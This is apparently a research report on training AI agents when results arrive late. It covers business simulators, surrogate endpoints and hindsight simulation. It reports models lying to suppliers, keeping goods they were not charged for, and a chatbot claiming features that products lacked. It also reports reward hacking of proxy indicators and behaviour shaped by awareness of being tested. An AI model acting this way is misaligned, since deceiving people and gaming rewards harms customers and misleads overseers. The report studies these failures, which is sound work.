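| Claude Opus 5.5 | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
| Grok 4.7 | −$4,722 | $5,711 | −$9,939 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

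The other 13 models all earned less than the rule on average. A scripted expert, which follows wholesalers' usual practices and protects every regular customer from the first day, earned $10,795, more than any model.

Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well as the rule in normal quarters but about $8,000 worse in the others, so its main weakness was handling the delayed effects rather than buying in general.

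The leading models may have done well more because they started well than because they learned. By day 14, Gemini 4 Carbon was protecting every regular customer in both normal and customer-loss quarters, so it cannot have been responding to lost orders. By then, GPT-6 Astra was protecting 94% of its regular customers' products in customer-loss quarters and 78% in normal ones, a difference that could be due to early learning or chance.

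### Agents that diagnosed the problem rarely acted in time

Bansal and colleagues audited nine of the models, examining the 323 quarters in which short deliveries reduced later orders. In 69 of those quarters (21.4%), the agent wrote that orders were falling because of its own short deliveries. It also protected all six customers within three days of writing this in only 12 of the 323 quarters (3.7%).

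Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 quarters but never acted within three days of doing so. In one quarter where it had not made the connection, it wrote that "local cover will remain off until demand destruction is observed". It also decided to leave cover off in the normal version of that business, where doing so was harmless. In the customer-loss version, its unprotected customers ended up ordering 11% to 20% of what they would have ordered otherwise, and its notes on the last day still listed the question as unverified. Claude Opus 5.5 blamed falling orders on outside demand on day 33 of one quarter and did not turn on protection until day 71.

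One Gemini 4 Argon run went much better. The agent protected two customers on day 2, which later let it compare them with the other four. On day 10 it noticed that the four unprotected customers had roughly halved their orders while the two protected ones had not, and it protected the four that same morning.

The 3.7% figure somewhat understates the agents' performance, because an agent that protected everyone from the start had no lost orders to notice, and an agent could make the connection without writing it down. Most AI companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning. In 91 cases where an agent's notes explained why it had held back an order, the summary did not mention the reason.

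However, some changes of course that looked like learning were probably unrelated to lost customers. Agents made a broad change to their protection in 20% of the audited quarters, but also in 11% of normal quarters, where short deliveries had no later effect. None of the 15 models with data on protection over time had a statistically clear response to customer loss after day 14. Claude Fable 5.2, which was not among the nine audited models, had the largest apparent response. It extended protection by 26 percentage points in customer-loss quarters and 5 in normal ones, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4 to 44.

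Agents also failed to follow their own notes on simpler matters. In 107 of 136 cases where an agent wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days in a row, but it kept ordering too little and ran out on nine of the next ten days. When Bansal and colleagues reran such episodes with orders that followed the notes, the business gained between 1.3% and 2.7% of its quarterly sales.

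Sometimes the agent had no notes to follow. The simulator rejects any note longer than 4,000 bytes, with an instruction to split it. Gemini 4 Argon often failed to split the note, and in 15 of its 54 runs it went at least 40 days without saving anything.

### Training a model to act more consistently

Bansal and colleagues then trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model. They took recorded runs by stronger models on four of the businesses, returned the simulation to a morning between days 60 and 85, and had Qwen finish the quarter from there four times. The reward was 1 if a continuation ended with more profit than the recorded run, and 0 otherwise. The random events were the same each time, so differences in profit came from the buyer's decisions. The training used 64 continuations.

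The trained and untrained models were each tested on 12 quarters of a sixth business that had been kept out of the training. Both had the same instructions, which already told them to protect every customer from the first day.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters that lost more than $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Reversals of protection per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Recognised that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |
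| Average profit per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

Training hardly changed what the model recognised but made it act more consistently on what it did recognise. In its worst quarter, the untrained model drew the wrong conclusion from a single onion order, turned off protection 31 times in two days, and left customers 441 kg short.

The financial benefit is uncertain. The gain in profit was $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, so the true effect could be zero. Severe losses fell from three to one, but with so few quarters that could easily be chance. On the fifth business, which Bansal and colleagues used to develop the instructions, the trained model did better only because the untrained one failed to finish a quarter, which counted as a $25,000 loss.

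Protecting customers also shifted some of the cost to emergency local purchases. The trained model spent $11,868 a quarter on them, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra on the same business. It kept less than a day's stock on average, although suppliers took 1.3 days to deliver. About 90% of the emergency spending happened when the model could have bought from wholesalers on credit. In five of the 12 quarters, it ran out of money for emergency purchases and the protection failed. The instruction to keep stocks low enough to sell before prices had to come down may have contributed.

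The rule of protecting everyone from the start can also reduce profit. When Bansal and colleagues added it and the limit on stock to the instructions for the fifth business, average profit rose by $10,616 in customer-loss quarters but fell by $9,346 in normal ones. An agent that could quickly work out which kind of business it was in would avoid most of that trade-off.

An earlier attempt scored each morning's onion orders separately instead of scoring the whole quarter. Training raised the daily score, but profit over the 90 days fell. A large onion order could score well that morning and still use up money and storage space that other products needed. Scoring the whole quarter avoids this problem, and a simulator can produce that score without a three-month wait.

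### Vending machines and real shops

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine for a long period. Each task was simple, but performance often declined during a run. The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives an agent $500 and a simulated year, and scores it on its final bank balance. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. The best models now work steadily through the whole year.

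By November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484 and GPT-6 Astra was second with $15,515, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Andon Labs calculates that the best score has risen by about $822 a month. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

Agents are getting better at running a simulated business for a year, but these scores don't measure whether they learn from delayed consequences. Vending-Bench 2 has no matched version without delayed consequences, and an agent can earn more just by bargaining harder. Claude Fable 5.2, third on SMB Bench, came 12th on Vending-Bench 2 with $9,628. It recognised the test and remembered details from the paper describing it. The model suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business. It placed only small orders and paid about 40% more for the same goods, though 新智元 reports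 that Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution.

Some agents did well partly through dishonesty. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428, kept goods that suppliers had not charged it for. A real supplier that found out might refuse to deal with the company the following year, but a score based on the year-end bank balance would not reflect that lost business.

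*AutoVend* (2026) tests agents on a network of vending machines that share a warehouse, and each restocking requires a paid visit. Four of the five agents did worse than a rule-based inventory system, much as most models did on SMB Bench.

### What a simulator can and cannot show

Bansal and colleagues wrote the rules of their simulator, so they know that short deliveries caused the fall in orders. They can also rerun the same morning with one decision changed and measure the difference. Nobody can do this outside a simulator, so tracing a loss to its cause there requires causal inference.

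The results do not show how often real businesses face such effects, because Bansal and colleagues kept only 18 of 42 candidate tasks and required the delayed effects in those 18 to do measurable damage in most of the stores. All 18 involve the same kind of business, with complete records and effects that appear within weeks. Failure under these conditions is more informative than success would be. An agent that does not act on a simple pattern in its own notes is unlikely to do better on a decision whose results take two years and have many causes, unless people review its notes and prompt it to act.

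Agents may also behave differently when they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that, in 43% of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice. Anthropic said little about how the model's behaviour changed. Those audits were not business simulations, but Claude Fable 5.2's suspicion of its suppliers suggests that the same problem can arise in business simulations too.

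A test with real customers avoids some of these problems. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents come up with their own businesses and run them with real money. In December 2026, the 15 businesses listed on its page had made 12 sales in total, and all 15 were losing money. New businesses often lose money at first, so it may take months to learn which of the agents' decisions were mistakes.

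## Leading indicators in place of final outcomes

A company that cannot wait a year to learn whether advice worked can use a leading indicator, an earlier measurement that tends to predict the final outcome. For example, if customers who reorder within 30 days usually stay for years, the developer of an AI adviser could score its advice on 30-day reorders. Statisticians and medical researchers call such a measurement a surrogate.

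If a 30-day indicator had replaced the 270-day wait for the flawed business adviser's results, the loss would have been $60 million instead of $300 million. But if the flaw had raised reorders, training on reorders would have reinforced the flaw.

### Prentice's criterion

Medical researchers often want to know whether a treatment saves lives before enough patients have died to show it, so they may measure the size of a tumour instead. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, asked for more than a correlation between the two. By his definition, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. His working criterion is

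λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t))

Here λ is the rate at which the true outcome, such as death, occurs at time t, S(t) is the history of the surrogate up to then, and x is the treatment. Once doctors know the history of a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve their estimate of the risk of death. Prentice also required the surrogate to help predict the outcome, so λ(t; S(t)) must differ from λ(t).

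Suppose two customers have identical reorder records, but only one of them bought from a branch that followed the AI's advice. Reorders meet the criterion only if both customers are equally likely to leave next year.

Prentice used breast cancer screening to show how demanding it is to replace a final outcome with an earlier one. Researchers hoped to use diagnoses of advanced cancer in place of deaths. They would have to define "advanced" broadly enough that cancers outside the definition hardly ever kill, but narrowly enough that screened and unscreened women face the same risk of death after an advanced diagnosis.

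A surrogate that works for some treatments may fail for others. Prentice wrote that blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes his criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. Checking them directly requires a trial that records both the surrogate and the true outcome, so researchers still have to wait for the true outcome.

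### The surrogate paradox

An action can improve an indicator that is correlated with good outcomes and still do harm. Chen, Geng and Jia named this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007).

The best-known case involves drugs for irregular heartbeats. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the drugs were approved because they made irregular heartbeats less common, and people with irregular heartbeats had a higher risk of cardiac death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested whether the drugs saved lives by randomly assigning heart attack patients to a drug or a placebo. The trial included only patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress.

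After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). Irregular heartbeats caused 43 of the deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early because of the deaths, but could not explain how the drugs caused them. An AI system rewarded for suppressing extra heartbeats would have learned to prescribe these drugs more often.

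Within a few years, cardiologists rarely relied on surrogates and normally ran large trials that measured what happened to patients, according to the National Academies. Specialists in other fields of medicine could not afford such trials and kept arguing for surrogates.

Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three ways the paradox can arise, which also apply to business:

- The action affects the outcome by another route. A discount may bring a quick reorder but teach customers never to pay full price.
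- Something else causes both the indicator and the outcome. Customers with large budgets reorder quickly and stay for years, but pressing a small customer to reorder does not enlarge its budget.
- The indicator improves for some people while the outcome gets worse for others. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a subscription service. Suppose 900 loyal subscribers watch 10 minutes more a week, and 100 who were thinking of leaving watch 5 minutes less. Average viewing rises by 8.5 minutes, but if 20 of the 100 then cancel, the service has lost 2% of its subscribers.

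### The surrogate index

A single indicator rarely captures everything an action does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into one prediction of the late outcome:

1. Take old records that contain both the early measurements and the late outcome, and estimate how the outcome depends on the measurements and on people's background characteristics. The resulting prediction is the surrogate index.
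2. Run a new experiment, wait only for the early measurements, and calculate the index for each participant.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treated group's. The difference is the estimated effect on the late outcome.

Suppose that in old records, each extra reorder in the first month is associated with $40 more profit over two years, and each complaint with $100 less. If an adviser's new strategy adds 0.5 reorders and 0.1 complaints per customer, its estimated effect on two-year profit is 0.5 × $40 − 0.1 × $100, or $10 per customer.

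The estimate is right if the experiment assigns people fairly and two assumptions about the link between early and late results hold. The early measurements must capture the action's whole effect, as Prentice required, and the same early results must predict the same late outcome in the old records and the new experiment. Athey and colleagues prove that nobody can test these assumptions with the two datasets alone, because the old records do not show who received the treatment and the experiment does not yet show the late outcome.

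Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. A randomised trial in the late 1980s had placed 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. They set aside Riverside's later results and tried to predict this increase from the early ones. The old records came from 13,725 people in three other parts of California.

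| Quarters of results used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme pushed people to take any job they could find, and its effect faded. Extrapolating from the first 18 months would have overestimated the long-term effect by more than 80%, while the surrogate index's estimate was within 0.3 points of the actual effect.

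But Athey and colleagues needed the true long-term results to know that six quarters were enough. With one quarter, the index would have missed most of the effect. They also used the long-term results to test their assumptions. With six quarters of data, they found no sign that the link between early records and later employment was incomplete, but it was not fully stable across places. People in Riverside had employment rates about 1.1 percentage points lower than people elsewhere with similar early records and backgrounds. A gap that is the same for the treated and control groups cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, which may be why the estimate was still good.

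The estimate depends heavily on these assumptions. Without assuming that the link is complete, the data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to 12.4 points. Assuming that the link is complete, but not that it is stable, gives a range of −7.6 to 19.4 points. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have matched late results in several studies. A developer could use one of these indices for a familiar kind of decision, but the library would not have one for a strategy that an AI system had just invented.

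### How much a stable link helps a learner

An indicator can also help a system that learns while it works. *Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) adds an early indicator to the bandit problem with K actions, T rounds and a delay of d. The learner immediately sees one of S possible states, and the loss, which arrives after the delay, depends only on that state. For example, the adviser with ten sales strategies might see at once which of five levels of interest customers show, but learn the profit a year later.

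If each state's average loss never changes, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee is of order

√((K + min(S, d))T)

"Delayed Bandits: When Do Intermediate Observations Help?" analyzes a learner that sees an indicator right after each decision but sees the resulting loss only after a delay. Its regret is its total loss beyond that of the best single action. With K actions, S possible indicator values, T decisions and a delay of d decisions, regret grows as √((K + min(S, d))T) if each indicator value has a fixed distribution of losses. If those losses can shift arbitrarily, regret grows as √((K + d)T), the same as without an indicator. For ten years of daily decisions with 10 actions, 5 indicator values and a one-year delay, the two rates are about 234 and 1,170, ignoring constants and logarithms.

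The learner benefits from a stable link because it needs to estimate only five averages. Once it has collected enough delayed results for a state, it treats that state's average loss as an immediate result whenever the state appears.

However, the figure of 234 leaves out the first year, when nobody knows which states are good. Esposito and colleagues prove that if the effect of each action on the states can change arbitrarily, this wait can add a term of about (d + 1)√S, or 818. That term remains the largest for about 45,000 days, or 122 years. A developer with good old records could avoid it, because observing a state whose average loss is already known works like immediate feedback.

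| What the adviser has | Regret over ten years |
|---|---|
| Profits a year later, or an indicator with a shifting link | 1,170 |
| Five states with a stable link it must learn | 818 |
| The same, without the cost of the first wait | 234 |
| Five states with a stable link it already knows | 191 |

More detailed indicators are not always better. Athey and colleagues recommend using several measurements because together they are more likely to capture the whole effect. But five measurements with three levels each make 243 states, and the learner needs late results for each state. In this example, the worst-case advantage over ten years disappears at about ten states. In one of Esposito and colleagues' simulations, with 14 states and a delay of only four rounds, a learner that relied on the states did worse than one that ignored them.

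### How training can break the link

In these results, the learner can't change what a state is worth. Training an AI system on an indicator may change what a state is worth, because training favors any method that raises the indicator, including methods absent from the old records.

Athey and colleagues give the example of advertisements. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were often interested in buying. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people with no interest in the product, so the old link between clicks and interest in buying no longer holds. Prentice's reasoning implies that a surrogate has to be checked again for each new treatment, which here means each retrained model.

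Suppose a company's records show that customers who reorder within 30 days bring in $500 more over two years than other customers, so an index based on those records adds $500 for each early reorder. Better recommendations raise the early reorder rate by 2 percentage points, which adds $10 per customer to the index. A voucher that expires on day 30 raises it by 10 points, which adds $50, so training on the index favours the voucher. But most of the extra customers who reorder early would have reordered a week later anyway, and the company loses $5 per customer on the vouchers. A developer that retrains every month will do so 24 times before the first two-year results arrive.

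As the vouchers spread, a reorder becomes a weaker sign of loyalty. This moves the developer from the case where the indicator cuts regret to the case where improvement isn't guaranteed. Bansal and colleagues had a similar problem when training raised their daily onion score but lowered the business's profit.

Training on an indicator sometimes works. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared policies for deciding which customers a company should target. A policy trained on the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing approach. But after only one month, a surrogate index gave a good estimate of the effect on 18-month revenue. A policy trained on the index did about as well as one trained on the true outcome, though the test could have missed a real difference. A language model has many more ways to raise early revenue at the expense of later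 revenue, because it can write new offers, while a targeting policy only chooses who receives one.

### Evidence from online platforms

Online platforms have more experience with this problem than most AI developers. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The platforms usually test a change for three days to three months, but they care about results over a quarter or a year.

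The experts agreed that an early benefit rarely turns into a later loss. In 95% of cases across 200 Netflix experiments, the decision to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that running more short tests is probably worth the loss of reliability. Two months is short compared with the delays in research or policy.

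Reversals do happen, and changes to the quality of content are among the cases where the experts thought them most likely.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality checks, such as those against clickbait, for a group of users | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
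| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time after three months |

In each case, the version with worse content looked better at first. A system trained on one month of Facebook activity would have learned to show more clickbait, much as OpenAI's thumbs-up signal may have encouraged flattery.

The low rate of reversals may not carry over to training. It comes from changes that engineers proposed, often because they expected them to help users. Suppose that only 20 of 1,000 possible changes raise the indicator but worsen the final outcome, and that each of these raises the indicator more than any other change does. Reversals are then rare among the 1,000, but a developer that keeps the 20 highest-scoring changes will keep exactly those 20. Sigerson and colleagues also warn that systematic public evidence is scarce, and that teams tend to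 end tests with very large effects early, so the long experiments are not a fair sample.

A later measurement can still be a poor guide to what people want. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) points out that when platforms moved beyond clicks and likes, most adopted long-term retention as their measure of value. People may keep using a service because they are addicted to it. Training an AI companion on whether users return after a year could therefore reward it for addicting them, and waiting longer would not reveal the problem.

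### Keeping an indicator useful

Each added indicator closes off some shortcuts. For example, measuring time spent on the website as well as clicks would expose most clickbait, since people who click by mistake soon leave. But a model may still learn a shortcut that raises every indicator. The workshop experts generally preferred simple indices, because managers need to know why an index moved. A developer also needs to know this to notice what its model is exploiting.

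A developer can re-estimate the link between a leading indicator and the final outcome as outcomes come in. But if the developer retrains the model monthly and outcomes take two years, the newest complete results come from a model 24 versions behind the current one.

A developer who estimates the link between indicator and outcome from ordinary usage records will exaggerate the effect of an extra visit, because people with more free time use a service more both now and later. In a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, estimates from such records were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a correction for hidden causes of this kind, but Sigerson and colleagues recommend learning the link from experiments where possible.

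That requires at least as many long experiments as there are indicators in the index, and many companies have too few. Chance can also create a false link between early and late results, because a group that happens to contain more active users will look better on both even when the treatment did nothing. Researchers can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment in two and comparing the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other.

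Even a few long experiments can show whether an index works. A developer could keep a random group of clients on an older model for two years and compare their results with those of clients who received the updates. The group on the older model would miss any real improvements, and the experiment would show only the combined effect of many updates, but the experts thought some of these experiments were worth running despite these drawbacks. Sigerson and colleagues write that "there is simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment" for checking an index.

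Athey and colleagues suggest checking an index against intermediate results that arrive before the final ones. The developer in the voucher example could train on 30-day reorders, use the past relationship between reorders and spending to predict how much customers will have spent by day 90, and leave the day-90 figures out of the training data. If reorders rise by 10 points but spending does not rise as predicted, the relationship probably no longer holds. The developer would learn this in three months instead of two years.

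Like the year-long check for concealment, this check misses any harm that begins after it ends. It also becomes less reliable if the developer keeps retraining until a model passes, because the model that passes may be one whose vouchers expire on day 90. The platforms' experiments do not show how many rounds of retraining could occur before such a check stopped being useful, because they tested product changes rather than models trained to raise one indicator while another was held back.

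## Forecasts and simulations in place of final outcomes

A developer without past records linking a leading indicator to the final outcome could use a forecast instead. When the adviser recommends dropping a product line, a person or a second AI model predicts the company's profit over the next two years, once with the change and once without it. If the predictions are $2.1 million with the change and $2 million without it, the reward is the difference, $100,000, and the developer can train on it the same day.

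This works only if the predictor is accurate that far ahead, including about unusual actions the adviser may propose after more training. The adviser must also be unable to influence the predictor. If the predictor reads the adviser's report, training can reward a persuasive report rather than a good decision. Hiding the report from the predictor prevents this, but training can still favour decisions that the predictor happens to overrate.

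### Simulated hindsight

A customer who rates a chatbot's shopping advice right after the chat is also making a forecast, because the rating depends on how well they expect the purchase to turn out. The chatbot has just shaped that expectation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before giving a rating. The simulation comes from a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions.

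They tried it on three advice tasks: choosing a product in an online shop, a restaurant and an online course. In each, the chatbot sees the prices and eight features of three options, and the customer has to ask about them. The customer needs one particular feature and may also want the lowest price. The true utility of the customer's choice is

- 0 if the customer chooses nothing,
- −1 if the chosen option lacks the required feature,
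- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid.

A customer who needs an 8K television and can get one for $1,438 scores 1 for buying it and 0.77 for buying a different one for $1,860.

During training, the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B served as the customer, the evaluator and the world model, so even the "human" feedback was simulated. Training a small chatbot, Llama-2-7B, on immediate ratings in the shopping task raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the evaluator found out whether the purchase met the customer's requirement before rating the chatbot, final satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern.

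Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to make pretend purchases with help from a slightly newer chatbot, trained in one of the two ways. Each person rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the purchase met the requirement, and could return the item.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
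| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer that collected only the first rating would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The differences in the other three rows are far too large to be due to chance.

According to Liang and colleagues, the world model does not have to be very accurate. As long as developers keep the conversation out of its input, nothing the chatbot says can improve the simulated outcome, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer. Liang and colleagues tested this by replacing the large world model with the chatbot's own base model, which has a tenth as many weights. True utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger model and −0.71 with immediate ratings.

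This argument applies to what the chatbot says, but not to what it recommends. If the world model wrongly predicts that one brand of television lasts for ten years, training will reward the chatbot for recommending that brand, even if it describes the product honestly. The shopping task largely avoided this problem because a table of features already determined whether a purchase was suitable, but no such table exists for how customers will behave over the next two years.

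In one failure, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The evaluator learned that the purchase met the requirement and had no reason to mark the chatbot down. Telling the evaluator about every option would have exposed the omission. For a business decision, that would mean simulating the outcome of each alternative.

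The length of the simulation also matters. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows. If results count for 1% less with each day that passes, a 30-day horizon can miss up to 73% of the total possible value, while a two-year horizon misses less than 0.1%. But the proof assumes that evaluators see what really happens, and simulations usually become less accurate the further ahead they run. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not capture long, multi-stage processes. The chatbots they tested also had only seven or eight billion weights and advised on single purchases, so the results are encouraging evidence about honesty but weak evidence about two-year business decisions.

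### Predicting which research idea will work

Predictions about AI research can be tested more rigorously, because someone can run the experiment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting around a model's safeguards. The task was to predict which idea had done better on more of the paper's benchmarks.

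Trained on 6,000 pairs of ideas and able to search older papers, GPT-4.1 picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 new pairs. Each new pair included at least one idea published after the model's original training data ended. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the winner with the ideas shown in both orders. Guessing separately for each order would score 25%, and guessing once and keeping the same answer would score 50%. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored 52%.

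Wen and colleagues also asked 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs of ideas about language models, with five researchers on each pair. The majority was right on 48.9% of the pairs, and the trained system was right on 64.4%. With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy on such questions could be from about 50% to 78%. The system scored 63.6% on ideas that had never appeared online, which came from the execution study by Si and his colleagues.

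In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) matched the 77% with a model of only eight billion weights. They trained and tested it on results from public leaderboards for language tasks, where GPT-5 scored 61% without special training. On 705 newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the small model's accuracy fell to 46%, the same as GPT-5's. The version that did best on these pairs scored 49%, but it often justified its choice by saying one idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. All these scores are above the 25% expected from random guessing, but a predictor that is wrong or contradicts itself on more than half of new comparisons is a poor source of rewards.

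Records of similar experiments make forecasts much more accurate. For *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,653 records of changes to how models are trained or run, with the measured effect of each change. The records took about 172,000 hours of computing on advanced AI chips to produce. The researchers asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effects of changes it had not seen, with and without past records in its input. The table shows the average rank correlation, which is 1 if a predictor puts every change in the right order and about 0 if it guesses at random.

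| Predictor | Records from the same setting | Records only from other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 without records | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Average of the most similar past changes | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Linear statistical model | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 with records | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The two columns come from different sets of experiments, so only the rows within each column are comparable. The simple methods used the same records as Claude, but did badly when the records came from other settings. In one case, the task was to predict the effect of a change to Muon, an algorithm that adjusts a model's weights. Similar changes had usually helped in other settings, so the method that averages the effects of past changes predicted an improvement. The new setting already used Muon, and the change made results worse. Claude predicted the size of the harm almost exactly, even without records.

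Wang and colleagues also compared 13 language models in one setting. The weakest model with records ranked changes slightly better than the strongest model without them (0.64 compared with 0.62). A developer may therefore gain more from keeping records of late outcomes than from using a stronger model. However, the transfer tests covered only similar methods of pretraining language models, and in one of the five settings, records from the other settings did not improve the choice of experiments.

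Bansal and colleagues had five models predict the results of 288 machine-learning ideas without giving them any past records. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether an idea would help or hurt 82% of the time. Its predictions explained 94% of the variation in results on one task but only 39% on another, so a developer could not assume that a model that predicted well on one task would do so on the next. All five models underestimated large effects. Under a simple statistical model, the idea that Claude Opus 5.5 ranked highest would deliver about 70% of the gain from the best idea available.

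Predictions are already useful for deciding which experiments to try first. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, used them to choose which experiments an AI research agent should run, and the agent achieved in about 15 hours what had taken it 24 hours without them. A wrong prediction in that setting wastes an experiment, but running the experiment reveals the error. If a developer trains on the prediction instead, there may be no experiment to reveal the error.

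### How training wears out a predictor

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, measured how quickly training on forecasts instead of outcomes can go wrong. They trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose improvements to other models. Another model, GPT-6 Sol, read 100 records of real experiments and predicted how much each proposal would help, and its prediction was the reward.

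Early in training, the predictor put 72% of pairs of proposals in the right order. By step 128 this had fallen to 37%, which is worse than chance. The predictor had not changed, but the model in training had learned to make the kinds of proposal that it misjudged. For example, the predictor predicted that one change to an optimiser would help, when it did harm. By step 64, that change made up 79% of the proposals for the model in question, up from 30%.

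In another version, the researchers paused training three times to run some of the proposals that the predictor rated highest, and added the real results to the predictor's records. After the first pause, the harmful change fell to 8% of proposals. The predictor's accuracy stayed above 60%, and the trained model proposed better improvements than GPT-6 Sol. Running randomly chosen proposals instead of the highest-rated ones gave considerably worse results, because it often missed the errors that training was about to reinforce.

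Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, explain the problem mathematically. They divide a predictor's error into random noise and bias, which is a consistent tendency to overrate or underrate certain work. For a model trained for T steps on predicted scores alone, they prove that

J* − J(T) ≤ ε(T) + O(B²) + O(σ²)

J* is the best achievable average score and J(T) is the model's expected score. B is the largest bias, σ measures the noise, and ε(T) is the ordinary learning error, which shrinks as training continues. Smaller training steps reduce the effect of noise, but no amount of training removes the bias term. The proof relies on assumptions about the shape of the learning problem that may not hold for real neural networks.

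Yang and colleagues then trained an agent with nine billion weights for machine-learning competitions. When trained on real results, it beat 18.8% of human entries on average, and training took 1,174 hours of chip time. When trained on predictions alone, it beat 16.1%, and training took 330 hours. When the researchers obtained real results for about a tenth of the tasks in each round and used them to correct the predictions, it beat 21.6%, and training took 349 hours. The correction can stretch or shrink the predicted scores but cannot reverse their order, so on its own it would not fix a predictor that gives the worse of two options the higher score.

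A few real results were enough in both studies because they arrived during training. If each of the three checks by Lin and colleagues took nine months, they would add more than two years to the training. The developer could skip the checks, but the predictor became worse than chance without them. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) recommends running experiments as a check and sending uncertain decisions to an experiment or a human, since a confidently wrong predictor can steer an agent towards harm. If a decision's outcome took a long time to appear, the human would also have to forecast it.

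### AI systems and expert forecasters

Many business and policy outcomes depend on elections, prices and other events that no experiment can reproduce. AI systems have become much better at forecasting such events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question in a summer 2026 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Chance could easily explain a gap that small. The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals in the 2026 tournament still did better than every individual AI system.

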